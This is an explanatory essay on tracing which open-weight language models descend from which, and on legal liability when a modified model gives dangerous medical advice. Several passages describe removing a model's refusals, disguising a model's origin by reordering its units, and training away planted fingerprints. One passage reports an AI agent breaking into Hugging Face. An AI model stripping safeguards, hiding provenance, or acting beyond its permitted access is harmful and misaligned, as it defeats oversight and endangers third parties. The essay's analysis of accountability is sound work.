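Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Investigators can measure how closely two sets of weights match by calculating their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated weights. If unrelated weights behave like independent random numbers, the correlation between two tables of 67 million weights will typically differ from zero by about 1/√67,000,000, or 0.00012. Even a correlation of 0.01 is about 80 times larger than the typical value for unrelated weights.

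Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units, along with their connections, without changing any of its answers. The model's weights then no longer line up with its parent's, so an investigator has to match the units again before comparing the two models.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of rearrangement into a statistical test. The researchers shuffle one model's units to make many copies that behave identically, then check whether the unshuffled model resembles the suspect more closely than the copies do. If the two models were unrelated, the original order would match the suspect no better than any other order, and would beat 99 shuffled copies only 1 time in 100. On 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair, and it still worked after long fine-tuning.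 The researchers also designed a version to withstand deliberate disguise, but it has no exact error rate.

A merge can leave an even clearer trace. Suppose one weight is 0.54 in B's version, 0.40 in the medical model and 0.47 in C's merge. Averaging the parents equally, with λ at 0.5, gives exactly 0.47. One match isn't evidence of a merge, because some value of λ fits any number between 0.40 and 0.54. But if λ = 0.5 also fits billions of other weights, the match cannot be a coincidence. The investigator needs the files of both parents, and the fit is less exact if C used a more complicated recipe or trained the merged model afterwards.

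Comparing weights usually fails after distillation, in which someone trains one model on another model's answers. The new model can have a different design and entirely different weights. Comparing weights also requires the suspect's files, which D might hand over only under a court order.

### Comparing answers

An investigator who can only send prompts to the app has to compare its answers with those of other models. Suppose A's original and the app produce the same next word for 640 out of 1,000 prompts. That alone proves little, because any two competent models often agree, so the investigator gives the same prompts to several models known to be unrelated to the app's. If the closest of these matches the app on only 520, the extra 120 matches suggest that the app's model descends from A's.

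*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested a method of this kind on more than 600 models. The method found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the models it identified as descendants really were. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than the 70 billion in A's model.

Those error rates may be acceptable when other evidence already points to one suspect, but they are riskier in a search through thousands of models. Suppose a test finds 85% of true descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If 100 of 10,000 models descend from A's, the test would flag 85 real descendants and 99 unrelated models, so more than half of the flagged models would be unrelated.

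Removing refusals changes few ordinary answers, so B's version should still resemble A's. A merge is harder to trace because its answers may resemble both parents' to different degrees. Distillation is harder still, because the new model may answer much like its teacher, and nobody can tell from that similarity whether somebody copied A's weights or only trained on A's answers. A court might treat those cases very differently, since A supplied no part of the app if somebody only trained on its answers.

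### Planting a fingerprint

Before release, A could have trained its model to answer a secret, meaningless question with a secret phrase. If the app later answered the question with that phrase, its model would almost certainly be descended from A's.

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fingerprinted 11 language models by training each to answer a secret question with a set phrase. The fingerprints withstood methods that fine-tune only a small part of a model, and later modifiers could add their own. Cong, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, found that such fingerprints could survive merging, while the watermarks they tested did not. A model distilled from a fingerprinted one would probably not learn the phrase unless someone happened to ask the secret question while collecting the answers used to train it.

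Fingerprints also have practical drawbacks. A would probably have to reveal the question to prove its case, and anyone who knows the question can train the response away. A's fingerprint also doesn't show whether B or C changed the model, and someone who publishes a model anonymously is unlikely to add one.

### Descent, authorship and cause

A court would need to know whether the app's model descends from A's, who made each change, and which change caused the injury. The available methods are best at showing descent, especially if the court can get the weights. Even then, similarity between two models doesn't establish which came from the other, and they may be similar because they share a parent. The court can usually tell which came first from upload dates and training records.

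Weights do not record who changed them. If B and a stranger ran the same fine-tuning on the same examples, their files could be almost identical. The patient would need ordinary evidence, such as account records, emails or the computer on which B trained the model. An upload is weak evidence of authorship, since some accounts publish hundreds of copies of other people's models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests research on cryptographic signatures for model cards. A signature would show that the holder of a particular key published the card, but B could sign under a false name or not sign at all.

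An investigator has to run an experiment to find the cause. In the earlier test of 100 questions about drug doses, A's original gave two dangerous answers, B's version gave three and C's merge gave twenty. Those results don't show how many the merge would have given without B's changes. The investigator could find out by repeating C's merge with A's original in place of B's version, using the same λ, and asking the questions again.

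| Dangerous answers from the rebuilt merge | What it suggests about B's change |
|---|---|
| 19 | It made almost no difference |
| 4 | It caused most of the danger, but only in combination with the medical model |

If the answer is 4, B's change and C's merge are both causes, although B's version alone was almost as safe as A's. The patient's own question should be tested separately, many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

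This experiment is easy to run if the files still exist and C kept the recipe. It also needs the instructions and settings that D used in the app. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that once researchers find a bias in one model, they could use a map of which models descend from which to warn people about the models derived from it. Such a warning would help D before launch, but it would not prove the patient's case, because later training might have removed the bias or introduced a worse one.

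### What licences ask of each person

Licences, which already attach conditions to a model when it changes hands, could lead to better records. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 425 had an explicit licence but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. About 61% had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0, which covered 223 models.

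Under Apache 2.0, B must pass on a copy of the licence and mark any changed files as changed, but does not have to explain what the changes do. The licence also disclaims warranties and excludes contributors' liability for damages "to You", meaning the person using the licence. This exclusion may stop D from suing A over lost subscriptions. It does not limit the patient's claim, because the patient never used the licence or agreed to it.

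Apache 2.0 also contains a narrow indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's legal losses. Someone who offers customers a warranty must protect the other contributors from claims that result from it. If D guaranteed its doses and the patient sued A over that guarantee, D would have to reimburse A. D would not have to pay for A's own failure to test the model. If D has only $200,000, it could not cover most of a $1 million claim.

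Use restrictions could matter more in a medical case. The licence for Stable Diffusion, for example, restricts certain medical uses. If A's licence forbade medical advice and D accepted it, A could sue D for breaking the terms, though the patient normally could not. A could also use the restriction to argue that D took a risk A had expressly warned against.

### Why the terms lose their hold

A contract binds only people who agree to it. If B clicked to accept A's terms before downloading the model, A has a fairly ordinary contract claim, at least if it can find B. But C, who downloads B's version from B's page, may never see those terms. American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms he had not been properly notified of.

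Copyright can be enforced against people who never agreed to a licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another federal appeals court held that a programmer could use copyright to enforce the conditions of an open-source licence. This would help A against C if copyright protected weights as it does source code. Chae and colleagues think it probably does not, because copyright requires a human author, although no court has settled the question. If they are right, C does not need A's permission to use the weights, and so does not have to accept A's conditions.

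Developers also undermine their own restrictions. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but it releases them under permissive licences and doesn't mention the policy in their model cards. A modifier could reasonably argue that the licence had already given permission. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and lists the conditions for passing a model on, so it is hard to add a separate list of forbidden uses.

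Long chains make this worse, because some modifiers attach a different licence. If each of ten modifiers had a 15% chance of doing so, the last model in the chain would still have the original licence only about 20% of the time.

### Putting change notices in the model card

Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models. Their draft treats fine-tuned and merged models as derivatives and requires each one's model card to include a prominent notice that the model has been modified. It also attaches an acceptable use policy and lets the original developer terminate the licence of anyone who seriously breaks it.

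The notice is a good idea but requires too little detail. B could comply by writing "I changed this model" without telling C and D about the missing refusals. A separate template by the same researchers has fields for far more, including the parent models, the merging method, any safety tests made after the change, and whether the model avoids giving treatment or prescription instructions. But completing it is only recommended, so a modifier could leave it blank without breaking the licence.

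A better licence would require at least a list of parent models and a short description of the change. C would then have to disclose that one parent no longer refused dangerous requests. D would have a specific reason to test the app, and the patient would have evidence of what D could have known.

Critics object that people often ignore compulsory disclosures, as they ignore privacy notices. Chae and colleagues answer that people who modify models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This is true of many but not all of them. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who make and share image models, including a hair designer and a physiotherapist. A short form that such people can complete accurately would be more useful than a long one they copy from the parent model.

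A dishonest modifier could still write a false notice. Chae and colleagues suggest audits by outsiders and checks by hosting sites, which at least have access to the files.

### What hosting sites know and can remove

Most public release chains pass through a hosting site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which mainly offers image models. The host records which account uploaded a model and when, can count its downloads, and may have the uploader's email address or payment details. Civitai also lets users combine two uploaded models on the site, so it can record both parent models. In the United States, the patient could sue B as an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the host to hand over the account's records, though these might lead only to a disposable email address.

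A host can also remove a model, block an account, add a warning or require people requesting access to identify themselves. In 2022, a YouTuber fine-tuned an open language model on posts from the forum 4chan and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. Hugging Face later disabled the downloads.

Some chains have no public host. Of the 19 people Kang and colleagues interviewed, 12 shared models in private groups on Discord, a chat service, and six shared them only there. The sample is small and everyone in it lived in the United States, but it suggests that if public sites became much stricter, some modifiers could move to private groups, where investigators would find fewer records.

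The interviewees generally supported rules against obvious harms, but had no clear way to check whether a model was safe. They were unsure how to divide responsibility among themselves, the makers of the original model and later users. The norms of their own communities shaped their sense of responsibility more than the sites' formal policies. They also used attribution tools to build their reputations, so hosts could encourage modifiers to document which models they built on by giving them visible credit for it. This might work for people who want recognition, though probably not for B.

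### Can the patient sue the host?

In the United States, a host would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The 1996 law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Hugging Face could argue that C provided the merged weights and that it only stored them.

The patient could reply that weights are part of a product rather than information, or that the host helped create the harmful model. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied immunity to a website that required users to answer discriminatory questions, because the site had helped develop the unlawful content. A site that runs a merge for C is closer to that case than one that only stores C's file. But a site probably wouldn't lose immunity just for offering a tool that can merge any two models, harmful or not.

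Section 230 does not protect hosts from copyright claims, so it would not help Hugging Face in EVOX's lawsuit over car photographs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects hosts from such claims if they remove infringing material after a proper notice and meet several other conditions.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader rule, under which a host is not liable for illegal content that users store if it does not know about the content and removes it promptly after finding out. Governments cannot require a host to monitor everything it stores, but a sufficiently clear notice can count as knowledge. A notice that C's merge sometimes gives wrong doses might not be clear enough, because it does not show that the file itself is illegal.

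A rule that applies only once a host has been told of a problem makes sense for a site with millions of models, since the site cannot investigate them all. The rule would do little for the first person a model injures, because the host may not learn of the problem until that person complains, but it would do more to protect later patients.

### SB 1000 and the duty to withdraw permission

California has tried to make developers act directly against modifiers. Its AI Transparency Act requires makers of image, video and audio generators to embed a hidden label in their systems' output that identifies the provider, the system and the time. Anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the labelling step. The law originally required developers to revoke the licence of any licensee they knew had done this.

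Senator Josh Becker's bill SB 1000 rewrote this duty in 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) summarised the March draft, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) analysed the June one.

| Version | Deadline | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original law | 96 hours | Revoke the licence |
| Draft of 26 March 2026 | 48 hours | Revoke the licence |
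| Draft of 9 June 2026 | 72 hours | End the permission of an "identifiable" licensee |
| Law of 30 September 2026 | 72 hours | End an identifiable licensee's permission, or send a notice |

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, objected to the duty. They argued that open licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can safely build on what they receive. The bill already covered people who modify and deploy AI systems, and the four organisations thought it should be enough for developers to describe good practice in their documentation.

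Their objection is strong for Apache 2.0, whose copyright permission is expressly irrevocable. A developer that had released a model under it would have to break either the statute or its promise to licensees. The objection is weaker for some other open licences, such as the GPL, a widely used copyleft licence that ends the rights of people who break its terms. But those people know the terms from the start, and anyone who received a copy from them keeps their own rights.

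The June draft met part of the objection by covering only licensees the developer could identify and by stating that developers need not monitor anyone. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the final version went further and replaced compulsory revocation with notice, correction and reporting. The developer must tell licensees about their duties when it licenses the system, but no longer has to include a right of revocation in the licence.

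The law does not cover the health app, which produces text. Suppose instead that A releases an image model under Apache 2.0 and B, now a company with a known address, deletes the labelling step. If A learns of this at noon on Monday, it has until noon on Thursday to end B's permission or send B a notice. If A sends the notice at noon on Thursday, B has 96 hours, until noon the following Monday, to restore the labels or stop using and sharing the model, and to tell A which it did. If B does neither or does not reply, A must report B to California's Attorney General.

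A can therefore comply without revoking an irrevocable licence, which is most of what the coalition wanted. This also fits the principle that duties should depend on what someone actually knows and controls, which Slater (2026) draws from California's recent technology laws in *Supporting Openness & Safety*. Slater's example is a law on checking the ages of operating system users, which legislators amended to exempt distributors whose licences let people copy, change and pass on the software.

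Nobody can recall open weights, so the original duty would have achieved little even if every licence had been revocable. A notice does not remove copies either, but after it B can no longer claim not to know about the missing labels.

One weakness of the final law is that A has to act only on what it knows, so a developer that reads complaints carefully takes on more duties than one that ignores them. Once A knows of a problem and fails to act, the enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts separately for a developer, so a month's delay could cost $150,000. Earlier drafts limited claims against licensees to a court order and legal fees. The final text drops that limit, so B appears to face the $5,000 penalty too. Only public authorities can sue for the penalty, and none of the money is set aside for people the images have harmed.

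If B is anonymous, A has no duty to act against B. The host may be better placed to act. TechInformed reports that from 1 January 2027, the Act will prohibit hosting sites from knowingly offering a system that fails to add the required labels. SB 1000 removed the Act's threshold of one million monthly users, so this rule will also cover small modifiers' models that generate images, video or audio.

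What counts as compliance is less clear for an open-weight model. The Act requires the label to be extremely difficult to remove, but only as far as is technically feasible, and nobody can guarantee this once other people have the weights. The easiest case for a host is a model card that says the labelling step has been removed, because a host that has read the card could hardly deny knowing about it. A modifier who describes the change honestly is therefore more likely to have the page taken down than one who says nothing.

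## Dividing the loss, and strict liability for release

Even with good evidence of who changed the health app's model, the patient still has to win damages and collect them. Suppose a court finds that all four parties in the chain share the blame for the patient's $1 million loss. It assigns 10% to A, which skipped an inexpensive test before release, 40% to B, 20% to C and 30% to D. But nobody can find B, and C has no money.

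### What the patient can collect

Under several liability, A pays $100,000 and D pays $300,000. The patient recovers $400,000 and bears the other $600,000.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from A or D, whichever is easier. A and D then divide the loss between themselves. If the court spreads the missing shares in proportion to fault, A's 10% and D's 30% become a quarter and three quarters of the whole, so A pays $250,000 and D pays $750,000. If the court does not spread them, the division depends on whom the patient collected from. If A paid the $1 million, A could recover only D's own $300,000 and would bear the remaining $700,000.

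D may not have $750,000. If it has only $200,000, as in the earlier example, A ends up paying $800,000 although the court blamed it for a tenth of the loss. Under several liability, the patient would get $300,000.

A would call it unfair to pay 80% of the loss for 10% of the fault. The usual answer is that the percentages compare the wrongdoers' fault and don't measure how much of the injury each one caused. The patient normally has to prove that the injury would not have happened if A had been careful, and the same for D. California's highest court reasoned this way in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978). The alternative is to leave the shortfall with the patient, who did nothing wrong. Still, a jury's 10% is often little better than a guess, and the rule gives claimants a strong reason to look for a small fault in the richest company in the chain.

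### Which rule applies where

English and German courts use joint and several liability for personal injuries. The German Civil Code also makes the remaining wrongdoers cover the share of one who cannot pay, which would produce the $250,000 and $750,000 split. Under the EU's new product liability directive, businesses liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and D cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that B contributed. Australia keeps joint and several liability for personal injuries but mostly uses proportionate shares for property damage and financial loss. A pharmacy there that lost money because of D's app might therefore recover a smaller part of its loss than an injured patient would.

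American states differ widely in how they divide a loss. In the table, the claim is for negligence, and the loss is $600,000 in medical bills and lost earnings plus $400,000 for pain and suffering. A and D can both pay, and they share any missing amount in proportion to fault.

| Rule | Example | A pays | D pays | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Florida | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
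| Joint and several for financial losses, several for pain and suffering | California | $190,000 | $570,000 | $760,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Delaware | $250,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |

California voters chose the middle rule in 1986, after local governments and businesses complained about paying large verdicts for small shares of fault. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if its share of fault is above 50%, so the patient would recover $400,000 if D's share were 30% and $1 million if it were 51%. Massachusetts law ignores degrees of fault when wrongdoers divide a loss among themselves, so A and D would probably owe $500,000 each.

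Partners are jointly and severally liable for their partnership's debts, but the four are not partners. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill (2026) would also authorize joint and several liability for harm that a covered model causes.

Several liability gives A and D a reason to blame B. In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), Florida's highest court let a jury assign fault to someone who was not a party to the case. Each percentage point of fault that A and D can shift to B costs the patient $10,000. An anonymous modifier like B is easy to blame, because B did remove the refusals and nobody will appear in court to explain that this made little difference to the doses.

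### When one of two careless people caused the injury

A court cannot divide blame sensibly if it doesn't know who contributed. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two quail hunters carelessly fired toward a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both shooters had used the same kind of gun and shot, so Summers could not prove which had injured him. California's highest court held both liable unless one could show that he had not fired the pellet. Lawyers call this alternative liability, and German law has a similar rule.

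In the health app, suppose D sends half of its users' questions to C's merge and half to another hobbyist's, and keeps no logs. Neither hobbyist tested for dangerous doses, and both merges give the same wrong answer to the patient's question. The patient cannot show which one answered, but a court could still hold both hobbyists liable under the reasoning in *Summers*. That would matter if D had gone out of business, because the patient might be unable to collect damages from it.

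The rule is less useful in the original chain. There, the contributions of A, B and C may have combined, whereas only one hunter's pellet hit the eye. *Summers* also requires everyone who might have caused the injury to have been careless, so it would not help against an A that had tested its model properly. Courts also usually want all the suspects in the case, and B is missing. The patient may not need the rule anyway. Rebuilding C's merge with A's original in place of B's version can show what difference each change made, which no experiment could do for the hunters.

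### Could download counts replace market shares?

California's highest court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Around 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The court did not apply *Summers*, because the company that made the pills might not have been among the few she sued. Instead, it let her recover from each company in proportion to its share of the market, provided that the companies she sued together held a substantial share. A company could avoid liability by proving that it had not made the pills.

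Download counts might substitute for market shares. Suppose the patient knows that D used one of three medical models, P, Q or R, but D has deleted the file. The makers of all three were careless. Testers ask each model 100 questions about doses.

| Model | Downloads | Dangerous answers per 100 | Charge by downloads alone | Charge by downloads and danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 600,000 | 1 | $600,000 | $187,500 |
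| Q | 300,000 | 2 | $300,000 | $187,500 |
| R | 100,000 | 20 | $100,000 | $625,000 |

If downloads alone set the shares, P's maker would pay six times as much as R's, although R gives a dangerous answer 20 times as often. The rule in *Sindell* worked because every company sold the same drug, so a company with a tenth of the sales had probably caused about a tenth of the injuries. Modified models are not interchangeable, and neither are guns, which is partly why New York's highest court refused to use market shares in *Hamilton v. Beretta*. Wisconsin's highest court was more flexible in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005) and let a child sue makers of lead paint pigment whose formulas were not identical.

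Weighting downloads by danger, as in the last column, would be fairer, and it is more practical for models than for old pills because testers can still run any version that survives. But downloads measure use poorly. D downloads a model once and uses it to serve thousands of patients, while an automated system might download the same file every night and never run it. Many people also download models from accounts that repackage other people's work, so liability based on downloads may fall on whoever compressed a file and miss the person who made the model dangerous.

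Compressed copies of a single model are the closest parallel to DES. If five accounts publish nearly identical copies and the patient cannot tell which one D used, it would be reasonable to divide the loss among the accounts by their share of downloads. But someone who only compressed a file may not have been careless. In most cases D also still has the file or a record of its name, so there is no need to divide the loss by market share.

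### Liability without carelessness or a defect

The court could divide the loss only because it had first found each person at fault. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the patient would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, only that the activity caused the harm. The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply it to blasting and a few other activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider factors such as whether reasonable care could remove the danger, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to the community.

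Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that this doctrine already fits advanced AI, because AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. His main example is a break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI took nearly a week to recognise as its own. The example favours strict liability because OpenAI ran the agent itself and nobody else's decision came between the company and the damage.

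Releasing weights is a harder case. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic, flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car in a yard near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the company that shipped it strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. Judge Richard Posner explained that strict liability requires an abnormally dangerous activity, not just a dangerous substance. A could make a similar argument about the health app, since D would have caught the wrong dose by testing for it. The argument is weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Care by honest deployers can't prevent that, because the person who wants the weapon can download the weights too.

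### What the ARCH Act would change

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures, published in July 2026. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so a court would not have to decide whether they are. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

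The bill applies only to catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that develops, maintains or controls a model capable of such harm. The bill puts the 10²⁶ figure in brackets for legislators to adjust.

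All frontier developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable. The chain includes the developer of the base model and any frontier developer that materially fine-tuned it or released the weights. It excludes developers whose contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause. Suppose company E releases a frontier model and another frontier developer, F, fine-tunes it. An attacker uses F's version to cause $2 billion in damage, and a court assigns 30% to E and 70% to F. If F can pay only $400 million, E owes the remaining $1.6 billion, compared with $600 million under several liability.

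Under a separate clause, whoever releases open weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment or derived model within five years of release. If E publishes weights in March 2027 and somebody's fine-tuned version causes such a catastrophe in February 2032, E is liable. The victims have six years from discovering the injury to sue, so E could face a new claim in early 2038.

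It is unclear whether this clause adds to E's liability or limits it. The general rule makes a frontier developer liable for all catastrophic harm from a frontier model, with no time limit and no requirement that the harm be foreseeable. A court might therefore treat the clause as a milder rule that replaces the general one for open releases, or it might decide that the general rule still applies after five years. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term that the bill uses repeatedly but never properly defines. A legislature that adopted the bill would need to settle both points, since a developer could hardly insure a release without knowing when its liability ends.

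The rule for adding up deaths may be more lenient toward open models than the sponsors intended. It counts deaths from models "developed or controlled by a single frontier AI developer". Suppose 120 small health apps run different modified versions of E's model, and each kills one patient in the same year. The total would clearly pass 100 if E hosted all the versions, but with open weights E controls none of them and could argue that it developed only the original.

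### Who stays outside the ARCH Act

Deployers, hosting services, users, toolmakers, universities, and companies that build a model into their products are exempt from liability under the ARCH Act unless they are frontier developers or share management with one. A university that ran a frontier training project through a consortium could lose the exemption. Exempt parties can still be liable under other laws. A frontier developer cannot use a contract to make an exempt party cover the developer's liability under the bill, so part of the indemnity in Apache 2.0 would be void.

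The bill would not help the patient. One injury is far below the threshold of 500, and A used too little compute to be a frontier developer. The bill doesn't cover B, C or D either. The patient would have to rely on negligence and product liability, both of which the bill leaves intact.

Even in a catastrophe, someone like B would owe nothing under the bill. Suppose a hobbyist removed the refusals from E's model and a terrorist used the modified model to kill 300 people. E would owe full damages even if it had not been careless, but the victims' relatives would have to prove that the hobbyist was careless. This makes sense as a way to compensate the relatives, because the hobbyist has no money, but it is an odd way to assign responsibility.

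The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. This applies only partly to open models, because anyone can test the published weights, but the training data and the developer's internal debates about whether to release the model usually stay private.

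### The federal SAFE AI Act

Members of Congress are considering a broader federal bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, said the bill would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published the text as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

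*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft would also require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months. Neither this account nor the sponsors' announcement covers modified versions, which matter most for open release.

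A liability rule for "their models" could cover only A's original or also everything that strangers make from it. Under the wider reading, A would be liable for what a model it had never seen does, and few companies would publish weights on those terms. The safety standards raise a similar problem. If government evaluators test a model as released, an open model can pass like any other. If they first fine-tune it to remove the refusals, as modifiers certainly will, every developer of a dangerous enough model would fail. The second test is more realistic, and it could end open release of the most capable models without an explicit ban.

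The draft's liability rule might not help the patient much on either reading. An action against a third party suggests an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, but D's customer asked for advice and received a bad answer.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties have separately called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse the models. Liability for users would cover D, and possibly B and C if they had run the model themselves.

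### The economic case for making the releaser pay

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A company that is liable only for carelessness has a reason to be careful, but no reason to count the injuries that happen despite reasonable precautions. Under strict liability it must pay for those injuries too, so it has to consider whether the activity is worth doing.

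In the earlier example, A expected its release to lead to three injuries of $1 million each and could prevent one of them with a $200,000 test. Under negligence, A pays for the test and owes nothing for the other two injuries. Under strict liability, it pays for the test and both injuries, $2.2 million in total. A would then release the model only if doing so were worth more than $2.2 million to A itself. To prevent the other two injuries, it would also look for cheap precautions that no court would have thought to require.

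A court that applies negligence is supposed to decide whether A should have released the weights, but judges and juries are poorly placed to do so because A knows its model far better than they do. Strict liability leaves the decision to A and makes it pay for any harm that results. A can also insure against the risk, while a patient who has never heard of A cannot. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an article republished from The Conversation, makes a related point about fairness, that strict liability would move risk from society to companies seeking vast revenues.

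### The case against

A company that sells hosted access to a million subscribers could cover $2 million in expected claims by charging each of them $2 more, but a company that gives its weights away has no subscribers to charge. Suppose A's release is worth $50 million to users but brings A only $1 million, mostly in reputation. If A has to pay $2.2 million, it will not release the model, and the public will lose $50 million in benefits to avoid a much smaller harm. This is the best argument against strict liability for open release, and it applies most strongly to useful models with modest risks, such as the one in the health app.

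The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, such as the earlier example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. But strict liability may not stop that release either. A developer worth $5 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected payment is only $5 million, a twentieth of the expected loss.

Developers of open models also know little about how people use them. An insurer could ask D how many patients use the app and how often the doses are wrong. A could not answer either question or charge a risky user more. Slater says policy proposals often assume that one company controls a product's distribution and what happens downstream. He describes a letter from the summer of 2026 in which Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions on open weights. Nvidia and Microsoft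 sell the computing that such models run on, which is a reason to read the letter with some caution, but they could still be right about distribution.

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A company that must pay for every wrong dose has a good reason to keep its weights private and run the health app itself. That could well be safer for patients, but it would leave fewer companies in control of more services.

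Release could also move abroad. The ARCH Act is meant to prevent this by covering harm to a state's residents wherever the developer is based. But a judgment against a foreign company is harder to collect than to win if the company has no property in the country. If American developers stopped publishing weights, C would probably merge two versions of a foreign model such as Alibaba's Qwen, D would sell much the same app, and the patient would lose the one upstream defendant with assets in the country. The threat is smaller for large companies that want American customers, because courts can reach their offices and bank accounts.

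### Insurance and compensation funds

Legislators could instead require insurance, so that someone can pay without A being liable for everything. Many countries require drivers to buy liability insurance because a careless driver may have no savings. A similar requirement for businesses that sell medical advice from AI would solve the problem of D's $200,000. Insurers could charge less to businesses that test their apps, so businesses would still have some incentive to be careful.

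D's insurance would not cover B's share under several liability. Britain has dealt with a comparable problem, drivers who injure someone and disappear. Its Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A similar fund for AI could pay the $600,000 that B and C owe. A would still pay $100,000 and D $300,000, and the patient would recover everything without anyone having to pay for a stranger's fault. The fund would reduce deterrence very little, because B was never going to pay.

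The fund needs a source of money. The American program for vaccine injuries collects 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, but a tax on free downloads would raise nothing unless it charged people for copying a file. A levy on deployers' revenue is more practical. If 10,000 health apps each earned $100,000 a year, a 0.5% levy would raise $5 million a year, enough to cover the missing $600,000 for each of eight patients like this one. D's honest competitors would object to paying for B and C, though they also benefit from free models.

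New Zealand goes further with a public accident scheme that pays for treatment and part of lost earnings regardless of fault. In return, people generally cannot sue for compensation. The scheme would probably cover the patient, who would get help quickly but recover less than the full loss. Nobody would need to establish whether B's fine-tuning or C's merge had produced the dose. This makes things easier for the patient, but the next deployer may never learn that the model is faulty.

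A catastrophe would immediately exhaust a fund of this size. The nearest American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a common pool after a serious accident at any plant. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. The Act also caps the industry's liability, which makes the risk insurable but leaves the public exposed to losses above the cap. The ARCH Act has neither a cap nor an insurance requirement, and the Future of Life Institute itself argues that no insurer could absorb the harm it envisions. If so, strict liability needs something like the nuclear pool, because a company liable for a large enough disaster would go bankrupt before paying its victims in full.

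Ordinary injuries are easier to insure, because an insurer can inspect the app before covering it. The insurer could run the dose test that D skipped and refuse D a policy if the app failed. It would probably also require D to pin the app to one version of the model.
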